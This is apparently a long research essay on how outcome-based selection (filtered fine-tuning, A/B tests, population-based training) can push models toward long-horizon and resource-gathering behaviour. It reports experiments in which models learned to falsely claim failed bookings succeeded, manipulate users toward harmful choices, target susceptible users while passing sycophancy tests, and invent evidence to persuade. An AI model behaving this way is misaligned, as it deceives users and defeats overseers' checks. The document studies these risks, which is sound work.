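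It also assumes that each model trains only on winners. Developers normally mix in other material, as Meta does with its safety data and general instruction data. Ferbach and colleagues write the mixture as

pₜ₊₁ = (1/(1 + λ)) × reference data + (λ/(1 + λ)) × winners

where the reference data can be human-made examples or outputs of the original model. The average of e^r still rises above its starting level, but the model no longer drifts without limit. The authors proved a bound on its distance from the reference data when λ is below 1/(K − 1). For users who pick from four candidates, that means winners must make up less than a quarter of the training data.

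With very many candidates and reference data making up half of each training set, the share of the 1 per cent behaviour levels off at about 2.6 per cent. If reference data make up only a fifth, it levels off at about 50 per cent. These figures assume that the reference data keep showing the behaviour at its original rate of 1 per cent.

Selection can also spread traits that nobody is selecting for, as an experiment by Ferbach and colleagues shows. They took an image generator trained on ten classes of small pictures, produced 50,000 images in each round, and retrained it on 2,500 of them chosen using a reward. In one test, the reward was a separate classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes in the generator's output became more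 unequal over the rounds. When original pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose for a time. A habit of gathering resources could spread in the same way if it tends to occur in outputs that succeed for other reasons.

### The label sets the horizon

Next-token prediction scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token. But the transcripts used for fine-tuning can carry information about much later events if the developer decides which ones count as successes after those events have happened.

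Suppose the firm with the support chatbot keeps a transcript only if the client renews its contract 90 days later. On day 1, the chatbot suggests that the client connect its order database. The client does so and comes to depend on the connection over the next two months. When the client renews on day 91, the firm adds the day 1 transcript to its training set. Fine-tuning then makes the suggestion more likely, along with everything else in that conversation. In the formula, P(success | y) is now the chance that the client renews given the conversation, so it includes every effect the conversation has on renewal during those 90 days. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 would not prevent this, because fine-tuning has no future rewards to discount. The incentivized episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is at least 90 days long.

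This filter is hypothetical, and the documented ones rely on outcomes measured much sooner. The ten-minute reply predictions that Nie and colleagues describe at Meta can reward a response for keeping someone in the conversation, but effects that appear a month later cannot influence them. In other parts of their business, however, companies link customers' actions to much later results. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (2024) describes a system that estimates how much an action changes a customer's spending over the following 365 days. A firm with such records could use them to sort transcripts.

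The pressure from a slow label may be weak. In the chatbot example, 85 per cent of version B's clients renewed, against 75 per cent of version A's. If one suggestion caused the whole difference, filtering by renewal would multiply its odds by 0.85/0.75 ≈ 1.13 each round. A suggestion that began in 1 per cent of conversations would appear in only 3.4 per cent after ten rounds, and at one round per quarter it would take about nine years to appear in half. Connecting a database is unusual because it needs to happen only once. Most habits would spread more slowly still, because a renewal depends on hundreds of conversations and the firm would give all of them the same label.

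### When success reflects the customer

A transcript may also come from a client who would have renewed whatever the chatbot said. Suppose 90 per cent of large clients and 60 per cent of small ones renew, and the chatbot has no effect on either rate. The chatbot has access to each client's account record, and it suggests a database connection in 20 per cent of conversations with large clients and 5 per cent of conversations with small ones. If the two groups have equally many conversations, the suggestion appears in 12.5 per cent of all transcripts but in 14 per cent of those that pass the filter, even though it caused none of the renewals.

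The next model may learn to make the suggestion more often, depending on whether the firm leaves the account records in the transcripts. If the records are there, a perfect imitator learns to make the suggestion to 20 per cent of large clients and 5 per cent of small ones, as before. If the firm removes them, perhaps for privacy, the model can no longer tell the groups apart and learns the higher overall rate.

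*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) makes the same point about systems that recommend products or videos. Such a system has access to everything that led to its recommendation, so in principle no common cause should be hidden, but many standard practices discard some of that information. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* lists user-specific factors among the causes of confounding in the data models use to learn people's preferences.

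In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) considers firms that want to fine-tune on their existing business results instead of running costly A/B tests. He warns that this can teach a model spurious correlations, and proposes removing the influence of known confounders from the reward. Randomized data can also help. In an experiment in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), a method that relied on confounded outcomes did much worse than the same method with unconfounded ones. A method that combined confounded outcomes with a small randomized dataset performed well, even when the researchers reversed all the confounded outcomes.

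Confounding weakens the case that filtered fine-tuning favours whatever wins customers, because the process also reinforces some habits that merely accompany good customers. It is less reassuring about resource-seeking, because large clients have more data to connect and more permissions to grant, so a chatbot may ask them for both more often. Those requests could become more common through fine-tuning even if they did nothing for renewals.

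### Plans that passed a checker

Experiments on selecting for success have used labels that are available as soon as an output is complete or within a short conversation. They test the basic question of whether selecting on outcomes alone changes behaviour that the selector did not specify. None of them measures whether a model gathers users, data, permissions or money.

Corrêa and colleagues tested their loop with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 tasks from each of three planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. In Rovers, it directs robots that collect samples and take pictures on Mars. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes through a maze without getting them stuck. The model attempted every task, and a program checked whether each plan worked. The researchers pooled the valid attempts with those from earlier generations and kept only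 the shortest plan for each task. They then fine-tuned the original model on this pool to produce the next generation.

After five generations, the average number of solved tasks had risen from 52 to 154 in Blocksworld (196 per cent), from 41 to 206 in Rovers (401 per cent) and from 33 to 97 in Sokoban (196 per cent). Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The fifth generation still failed more than three quarters of the tasks of each kind.

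The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks that supplied its training data, so a model might have memorized its predecessors' answers. Memorization cannot explain much of the Blocksworld result. The fifth generation trained on valid plans for 356 tasks but solved only 154 on average. It also produced many plans of up to 35 steps, whereas the original model's plans rarely exceeded 20. Longer plans became common because harder tasks require them, even though the filter favoured the shorter of two valid plans for the same task. In this case, selecting for success led the model to plan further ahead, but only within a single task.

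When Corrêa and colleagues removed the filter and trained on all the Blocksworld attempts, valid or not, the fifth generation solved 79 tasks. About a quarter of the improvement seen with filtering therefore came from practice with the format and instructions, and the rest depended on choosing successes. The filtered version also used only 356 attempts, compared with 4,017 for the unfiltered one.

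### Approval from simulated people

Customers are easier to fool than a program that checks plans. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round they collected conversations with the latest model, trained it towards the liked ones and away from the disliked ones, and deployed it again. Preliminary tests with a variant of expert iteration, which trains a model to imitate the best outputs, gave similar results.

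In one setting, the model helped users book travel with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and could act on the advice before rating the next reply. The simulation made those who went ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and push users towards the harmful choice. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows a model learning to raise its later ratings by changing what a user does outside the conversation.

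In a therapy setting, the researchers had only 2 per cent of users reward the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Selecting outputs that succeeded can thus produce a behaviour that appears only with the customers on whom it works, and it would barely change an average over all customers.

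Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the trained model then stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from booking at all, which was harder to detect. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training set. They briefly tested training over as many as ten steps, where manipulation should have more time to work, and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, so the test is weak evidence about long horizons either way.

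*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies a setting closer to a commercial market. El and Zou used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay true to the source material. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model for one round on the versions that won a majority, and tested it on 1,024 new items in each area.

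Llama improved in all three areas. Its sales pitches beat the original model's 56.3 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Qwen improved on elections and social media but hardly at all on sales, where it won 50.1 per cent of the time. Another model then checked the texts for several kinds of problem. The first three columns of figures below come from the main experiment. The last comes from a repeat in which El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and place instead of by biography.

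| Problem | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Change with second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% | +9% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% | +11% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | +13% | +25% |
| Populist language in elections | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | +6% | +14% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% | −12% |
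| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% | −12% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% | −25% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | +6% | −13% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | +27% | −8% |

El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation, comes from Qwen under a second training method, which also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. The rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in a hundred. With the same method, Llama's rate fell from 7.8 to 5.5. The summary of the results also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes from a Llama run with a 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation from a Qwen run.

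The checks were narrow. The disinformation test checked only whether a text contained numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from its source, so it would flag a harmless estimate and miss a lie without a number. The populism test checked for charged phrases such as "take back".

The increases in populist language and misrepresentation are the best-supported results, because they appeared in both models with both audiences. But success did not always cause them. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by half while its sales barely changed, and 0.5 per cent of 1,024 pitches is only about five. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself or from chance.

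El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Descriptions from Llama trained with the second method won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. That is close to the result with simulated buyers and very unlikely to be chance if the answers were independent. The answers were not entirely independent, because 38 people gave all of them and judged only 49 pairs of descriptions. The participants did not buy anything, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the sales gains as a quirk of the simulation.

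Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, applied much stronger pressure by using reinforcement learning on outcomes instead of imitation of successful outputs. Their game uses records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model acts as prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the prosecutor is rewarded only for the change in the juror's stated probability of guilt. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims are easy to identify.

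The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps and tested them on 100 new cases. A stubborn juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10 per cent. Before training, the smaller model raised this by 49 percentage points and the larger by 37; after training, both raised it by 86. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game also grew by more than 25 per cent, and these included distorting the evidence and pressuring the juror to change position. The models also made more invented claims in two settings outside their training, one about persuading a buyer to view a house and the other about nutrition advice.

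Across 8,800 games, the strategies most closely associated with a more convinced juror included logical argument and anchoring, which the researchers count as acceptable, as well as invention, misrepresentation and pressure. The reward did not depend on which kind the model used, so training could strengthen whichever it found first. Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. Later versions accepted more of these claims than earlier versions did, so at least some of the invention was probably not deliberate deception.

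Fine-tuning the models on 614 clean games before reinforcement learning reduced misaligned strategies by between 16 and 45 per cent, depending on the model and on who had played the games, but the strategies soon returned once training rewarded only the juror's belief. Penalizing each misaligned strategy had a longer-lasting effect and cut their use by more than half over 200 steps, but the models became much less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The best compromise combined the penalty with instructions about acceptable strategies and clean games from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Models trained to recognize invented claims did so almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

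## Choosing among whole models by later performance

Besides filtering outputs for fine-tuning, a developer can leave the training data alone and select among whole models by how well they perform later. Krueger and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration that this can undo myopia. They trained groups of small learners only on immediate results and periodically replaced the worst learners with copies of the best. Many learners came to give up immediate reward for more reward later, which almost never happened when learners were trained the same way without replacements.

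### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

The experiments concern auto-induced distributional shift, a change that a model's own behaviour causes in the inputs it later receives. A news recommender can drive moderate readers away with inflammatory articles, and it can change what the remaining readers want to read. Some shifts are welcome, as when a car's collision-warning system helps drivers brake in time and so meets fewer imminent collisions. Krueger and colleagues worry about models that make a task easier when the developer wanted them to get better at it. For example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by losing the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

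An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and is hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it shows the behaviour.

In the chatbot example, there is an incentive to suggest database connections if connected clients renew more often. Training on single conversations hides this incentive, but choosing versions by renewals could reveal it. Even when the incentive is hidden, the bot might still suggest a connection because the customer needs one.

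A learner that fails to pursue an incentive may just be too weak, too briefly trained or unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that any learner that the incentive was revealed to should act on it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code, and a learner passes if the incentive stays hidden from it.

### Population-based training

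The outer loop in these experiments was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune hyperparameters. These are settings that developers normally fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The algorithm trains many learners in parallel with different hyperparameters and scores them all after a set number of training steps, called the interval. In the version Krueger and colleagues ran, the worst 20 per cent then receive the weights and hyperparameters of the best 20 per cent. The algorithm makes small random changes to the hyperparameters, and training resumes.

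Models can be selected by a different score from the one training optimizes. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 translation models by ordinary gradient descent but selected among them by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one and which training usually cannot optimize directly. The final BLEU score on new text rose from 22.30 to 22.65. A company does something similar when it trains models on conversations and selects among them by renewals.

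This outer loop has more control than most because it copies weights, which lets it select directly for whatever behaviour they produce, and because it acts many times during a single training run.

Carlsmith describes a much simpler outer loop in an example that he credits to Mark Xu and calls unrealistic. A developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, updates them through ordinary training as they play, and keeps the agent that does best in the final game. If an agent can sacrifice reward in early games to play better in the last one, selection favours doing so. Each game starts afresh, so the benefit would have to come through the agent's own learning. For example, an agent that tried unfamiliar strategies early on might lose more of those games but have learned more by the hundredth.

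### Two unit tests

In the first test, a learner guesses two random numbers each round and tries to keep its squared error low. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance σ² in hard rounds and is always zero in easy rounds. If the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the next round is easy; otherwise it is hard.

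The expected squared error of a guess c for the second number is 1 + c². A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds 0.25 to the error in this round and removes σ² from the error in the next. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an average total error of 2, compared with about 1.25 for one that always guesses just above 0.5. Gradient descent on the current round's error does not account for the next round, so it moves the guess towards zero.

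The second test, which resembles the daily game of taking and giving, is a prisoner's dilemma: each side gains by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate. The agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more now, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that cooperates with probability p at every step earns on average

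p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

which is −½ if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The agent cannot observe its last action, and its whole policy is one number that sets its chance of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0.

Learners in both tests almost always passed without an outer loop, but often failed with population-based training, provided the population was large and the interval short. The researchers compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. They attribute the effect of size to the greater chance that a large population contains an exceptionally far-sighted learner for the outer loop to copy.

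In their prisoner's dilemma, the size of the population strongly affects whether any agent starts out likely to cooperate. Each agent starts with a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a formula converts that number into the agent's probability of cooperating. About 1.4 per cent of agents therefore begin with at least a 90 per cent chance of cooperating. A population of 10 has a 13 per cent chance of containing at least one such agent, a population of 100 has a 76 per cent chance, and a population of 1,000 almost certainly contains several.

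A shorter interval lets the outer loop select more often before the inner loop has pushed all the learners towards defection. A learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval, and that reward depends only on the learner's last two actions. Lengthening the interval from one step to two therefore makes the selection more far-sighted, but lengthening it further does not.

### A longer time scale, or a correlation

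The outer loop could favour cooperation in two ways. The simpler is that it responds to effects over a longer time than the inner loop does. Suppose five agents always defect, no inner loop is running, and one of them switches permanently to cooperation. With an interval of two steps, the cooperator earns −1 on the first step and 0 on the second, while the others earn −½ on both. The algorithm uses only the second step's rewards, so it replaces a defector with a copy of the cooperator. After four selections, all five agents cooperate.

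Krueger and colleagues tested this mechanism separately by replacing population-based training with REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the learners to maximize their summed reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

However, population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was one step, even though its horizon was then no longer than the inner loop's. The researchers attribute this to the same correlation that misleads Q-learning. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it probably starts from a better state.

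They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, again without an inner loop, until agent 1 begins to defect. They follow the agents for two steps and then write that the cycle repeats. The reward table leads to a different ending. Each row below shows the rewards for one step and the replacement that follows, with ties broken arbitrarily:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Replacement | Defectors afterwards |
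|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 each | Agent 2 copies agent 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −½ | ½ | 0 each | Agent 1 copies agent 2, which changes nothing | 2 |
| 3 | −½ | −½ | 0 each | Agent 1 copies a cooperator | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −½ | 0 each | Agent 1 copies another cooperator, which changes nothing | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | −½ | 0 each | Agent 2 copies a cooperator | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 each | Agent 2 copies another cooperator, which changes nothing | 0 |
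| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 each | None needed | 0 |

Defection spreads at first because agent 2 adopts the defecting policy when its own last action was cooperation, which gives it an advantage for one step. Once both defectors are affected by their own past defection, they earn less than the cooperators, and selection removes them.

The example shows how existing cooperation can persist, but not how it starts. If all five agents were defecting and one switched to cooperation, it would earn −1 on its first step while the others earned −½, and the algorithm would immediately replace it. Selection after every step can therefore favour cooperation only if the population already has some established cooperators, which is another reason large, randomly initialized populations fail the test more often.

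An agent could also exploit this correlation by reasoning about itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode may still decide not to press it if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned in the same way, because it may conclude that refraining goes with a reward of 0 and pressing with a reward of −9. Population-based training can produce a similar result with agents that do no reasoning.

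### Q-learning without an outer loop

Q-learning has no outer loop, so it isolates the effect of the correlation. The five runs described earlier, three of which produced cooperation, belong to a set of 30 in which 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. They still did so when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

This result depended on the agents' starting conditions. Each agent began with one invented memory of defecting after a defection, which set its first estimate of defection's value at −0.5, and with a state implying that it had just cooperated. Without starting conditions like these, the agents always learned to defect.

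In the cooperating runs, the estimated values of both actions stayed close to −0.07. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time and acted at random otherwise. An occasional defection after a run of cooperation earned ½ and raised the estimate for defecting. When that estimate exceeded the one for cooperating, the agent defected repeatedly. Each defection after the first earned −½, which lowered the estimate, so the agent soon had reason to switch back. In the other runs, cooperation nearly always followed a defection, so the estimate for cooperating fell to about −0.92, well below the −0.45 for defecting.

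In the discussion of *Non-myopia stories*, one participant argued for expecting myopia by default because nobody had shown non-myopia arising without meta-learning. Another pointed to the Q-learning agents. These agents are a counterexample, but their special start makes them weak evidence about what ordinary training tends to produce.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a crude simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, one reader arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article that reader will click and puts an article of that type at the top. Readers of the same type as the visitor then become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interests them. They also become slightly more interested in that type of article, whether they liked it or not. This last rule is based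 on research in which people found a false news story more believable if they had seen it before.

The experiment, repeated 20 times, compared 20 networks that learned independently with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. The simulation's rules make readers change even without population-based training. With population-based training, the networks became accurate sooner, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more in total. A single type of reader usually made up the entire readership after a few hundred steps.

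Networks that learn faster might change their readers faster, so Krueger and colleagues also compared equally accurate networks. The networks under population-based training caused less shift than the independent ones below 60 per cent accuracy and more above it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong performers can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

If that is right, testing a weak model may reveal little about a stronger one. But the 60 per cent threshold comes from one artificial environment and may not apply elsewhere. The general pattern also depended on the mix of readers starting out roughly even and changing faster than the readers' interests did.

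The simulation does not show that selection favours gathering users. Exactly one reader arrives at each step, so the networks can influence who visits the site but not how many. Driving readers away can even help if the remaining ones are easier to predict.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which gives each of N learners its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection, so it cannot benefit from what it did there.

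In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator still gives up ½, but the next learner to arrive gets the extra 1. Suppose that a share q of the population cooperates and that each learner is equally likely to follow any other. A cooperator's expected reward is then q − 1, and a defector's is q − ½. Defectors do better by ½ whatever the value of q, so the outer loop now favours defection, as the inner loop does.

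Context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It worked less well with 10 learners and selection after every step, where the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. No Q-learning agent came to cooperate most of the time.

On the simulated news site, context swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far the readers shifted under population-based training. The copies of the site begin with the same readers but diverge, so recommendations that suit one copy may be wrong for another. Without population-based training, context swapping mainly made it harder for the networks to learn.

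### Tests on language models

Nobody seems to have published a full replication of these experiments, or run the unit tests on language models with an outer loop selecting among the models. A few studies cover parts of the question.

Population-based training of language models is recent. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained groups of eight small models on puzzles, on mixed problems including mathematics and programming, and on tasks in simulated apps. Each group did better on average than eight independent models with the same computing budget.

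Their outer loop replaces models less readily than the one in the unit tests. It can replace a model only if that model is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than a set margin, because frequent copying would make the models too alike. It also scores them on a fixed set of validation tasks. A model's actions on one task cannot make a later one easier, so the benchmarks contain no incentive of the kind that Krueger and colleagues studied. The results show that selection among whole language models can improve their performance, but they do not show whether it can also produce long-horizon behaviour.

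*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a proposal from the group behind the unit tests, considers two ways to give a language model the prisoner's dilemma. One is to explain the goal in a prompt, but the answer might depend on the wording. The other, more direct way is to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. If the model still cooperated after this training, the proposal would treat that as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign and advise against deploying it.

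That conclusion seems too strong. The proposal acknowledges that a model might cooperate because it was imitating far-sighted people in its training data. A model that had read the original paper might also recognize the test and hide its tendencies. The unit tests were meant to assess learning algorithms, so running them on one finished model would not test the effect of an outer loop.

An early experiment, *Steering Behaviour*, tested whether OpenAI's InstructGPT models would sacrifice accuracy on one token to avoid unpleasant tokens later in the same answer. The researchers prompted the models to choose with equal probability between two options with neutral labels such as A and B, one harmless and the other offensive or false. Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four models favoured the harmless option's label. The researchers first took this as a sign that the models were looking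 ahead, but then realized that a myopic model might avoid a label just because it appeared next to offensive text in the prompt. They left tests across separate episodes for future work.

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied a process closer to auto-induced distributional shift. A deployed model's outputs affect web pages, people and computer systems, which in turn affect its later outputs. They found that a model can optimize an objective through this loop while causing harmful side effects. This happens while the model is in use, with no outer loop choosing between models. Language models can therefore take part in the necessary feedback, but no one has tested whether selection would strengthen their use of it.

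### From learners to checkpoints

Most parts of the experiments have a counterpart in a company, though none matches exactly:

| In the experiments | In a company | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A population of learners | Candidate checkpoints | A company compares far fewer than 1,000 |
| Training with a discount factor of 0 | Training on single conversations or tasks | The company's episodes may contain many steps |
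| Reward on the last step of an interval | Renewals, return visits or revenue | The company's measure may play no part in training |
| Each learner's copy of the environment | The customers who use each version | Customers can switch versions or influence one another |
| Copying weights and hyperparameters | Building the next release from the winning checkpoint and recipe | The company may start again from other weights |
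| The interval | The time between releases | Training makes many more updates between selections |

A company may also have trouble telling which version caused a result. In the five-agent example, agent 2 does well at step 2 because its environment still reflects an earlier act of cooperation. Similarly, if the chatbot firm gives a new version C to clients who connected their databases under version B, those clients may renew at a high rate even if C never suggests a connection. The firm might then keep C and lose B's habit of suggesting connections, which produced the renewals. Selection is more likely to preserve that habit if each version keeps the same clients until its own effects appear.

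Many companies reassign users to versions for each A/B test, which resembles context swapping. This can stop a version from benefiting in a later test from what it did in an earlier one. But effects that appear before a test ends still count, including return visits on the fifth day of Meta's seven-day comparisons. To remove those too, a company would have to move users between versions during the test, which would make it harder to tell which version had brought them back.

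People also make or approve many of a company's choices among models. Population-based training copies whichever learner scores highest, whereas a developer can read transcripts and reject a version whose behaviour looks wrong. Developers do not always do this. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts about it.

In one respect, the unit tests make it harder for the outer loop to select far-sighted behaviour than a market might. Krueger and colleagues chose rewards that put present and future performance in conflict, so the inner loop constantly trains against cooperation. They also describe environments in which the far-sighted action does not reduce immediate reward, or even increases it. The two versions of the chatbot earn equal rewards per conversation, so suggesting a database connection does not lower reward in training. The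 inner loop would then not counteract selection by renewals, although the firm would still need a version with the habit among its candidates.

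## Why revenue and usage can favour gathering resources

In the unit tests, a cooperating agent gave up reward on one step to get more on the next, but it accumulated nothing. A long selection window favours any behaviour with lasting benefits, and a reputation for accurate answers may last as long as a collection of permissions. Further conditions must hold before selection produces a resource-favouring disposition (a tendency to gather resources, whether or not the model represents that as a goal).

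Selecting models by revenue favours gathering resources only if the revenue comes from a stock that carries over from one period to the next, such as customer accounts, connected databases, stored data, permissions or a client's budget. The model's behaviour must also change the size of that stock, and the selection window must be long enough to count the resulting revenue. If the developer then gives the winning model more traffic, data and compute, its advantage grows with each round of selection.

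### A choice between two behaviours

Suppose the chatbot firm tries two behaviours on equal numbers of accounts. Under behaviour A, an account brings in 10 per period, and 90 per cent of accounts stay for the next period. Under behaviour B, the chatbot spends part of its time getting clients to connect databases and save their settings. An account then brings in only 9.5 per period, but 95 per cent stay. If each account brings in r per period and a share s of them stays, the total revenue over T periods for each account at the start is

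r + rs + rs² + … + rsᵀ⁻¹ = r(1 − sᵀ)/(1 − s)

| Periods counted | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 35.2 |
| 6 | 46.9 | 50.3 |
| 12 | 71.8 | 87.3 |

A firm that totals revenue over one or two periods keeps A, and a firm that totals it over four or more keeps B, although both are choosing between the same two behaviours. Over twelve periods, B earns about 22 per cent more. If a firm instead compares only the latest period's revenue, B is already slightly ahead in the second period, by 9.025 to 9.

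By the same formula, one extra account at the start under B is worth 9.5 over one period and 87.3 over twelve. An action that wins an extra account but costs 20 in immediate revenue therefore loses money over two periods and makes money over three, so a longer window can create pressure to accumulate accounts.

The developer may then give B a larger share of new accounts. If it assigns them in proportion to revenue over twelve periods, the odds in favour of B grow by a factor of about 1.22 each round. Starting from an even split, B would serve 73 per cent of new accounts after five rounds and produce most of the transcripts available for fine-tuning. If the developer simply drops the model that earns less, B would serve all new accounts after one round.

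This assumes that B's behaviour causes the higher retention and that the rates stay constant. The same arithmetic applies to a permission or connected database that leads to further paid work and that clients rarely withdraw.

### Selection without foresight

A model can show either behaviour without knowing about renewals. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, similarly argued that firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or motive led to the result. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners.

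Alchian also warned against inferring skill from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million people pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A developer who compares a few versions on a noisy measure such as renewals may likewise keep one whose clients stayed by chance.

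Later economists worked out which traits such selection favours. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews models in which an investor who saves at the highest rate in the market, and divides those savings according to the true probabilities, can eventually own all the wealth. Saving works like account retention. If two investors earn the same returns but one reinvests 95 per cent of their wealth each period and the other 90 per cent, the first has 1.91 times as much after twelve periods, which is also the ratio of B's remaining accounts to A's.

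In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved a related result for markets in which people can trade on every possible event. In these markets, only traders' discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. Among traders with equally accurate beliefs, those who give the future the most weight outlast the others.

Selecting for survival can favour different behaviour from selecting for profit. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. A different rule would give the firm its best chance of survival. By analogy, a developer who drops any product that loses its customers might select for larger reserves of accounts and data than one who keeps the most profitable product.

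The analogy with investors has limits. In markets where people cannot insure against every event, well-informed traders may save less than over-optimistic ones and end up with less wealth. A firm's profitability also depends on prices, which change as its rivals grow, so inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. And investors own what they save, whereas a developer can move accounts from one version of a chatbot to another.

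### Applying the argument to AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces will produce AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies to AI: individuals differ, later generations inherit their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Successive versions of a commercial model can meet all three. Hendrycks adds in lecture slides from 2024 that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future agents will therefore have selfish tendencies.

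"Selfish" here describes effects as well as motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI's behaviour as selfish when it helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. Behaviour B could similarly count as selfish if clients came to depend on the chatbot, even if the model had no motives.

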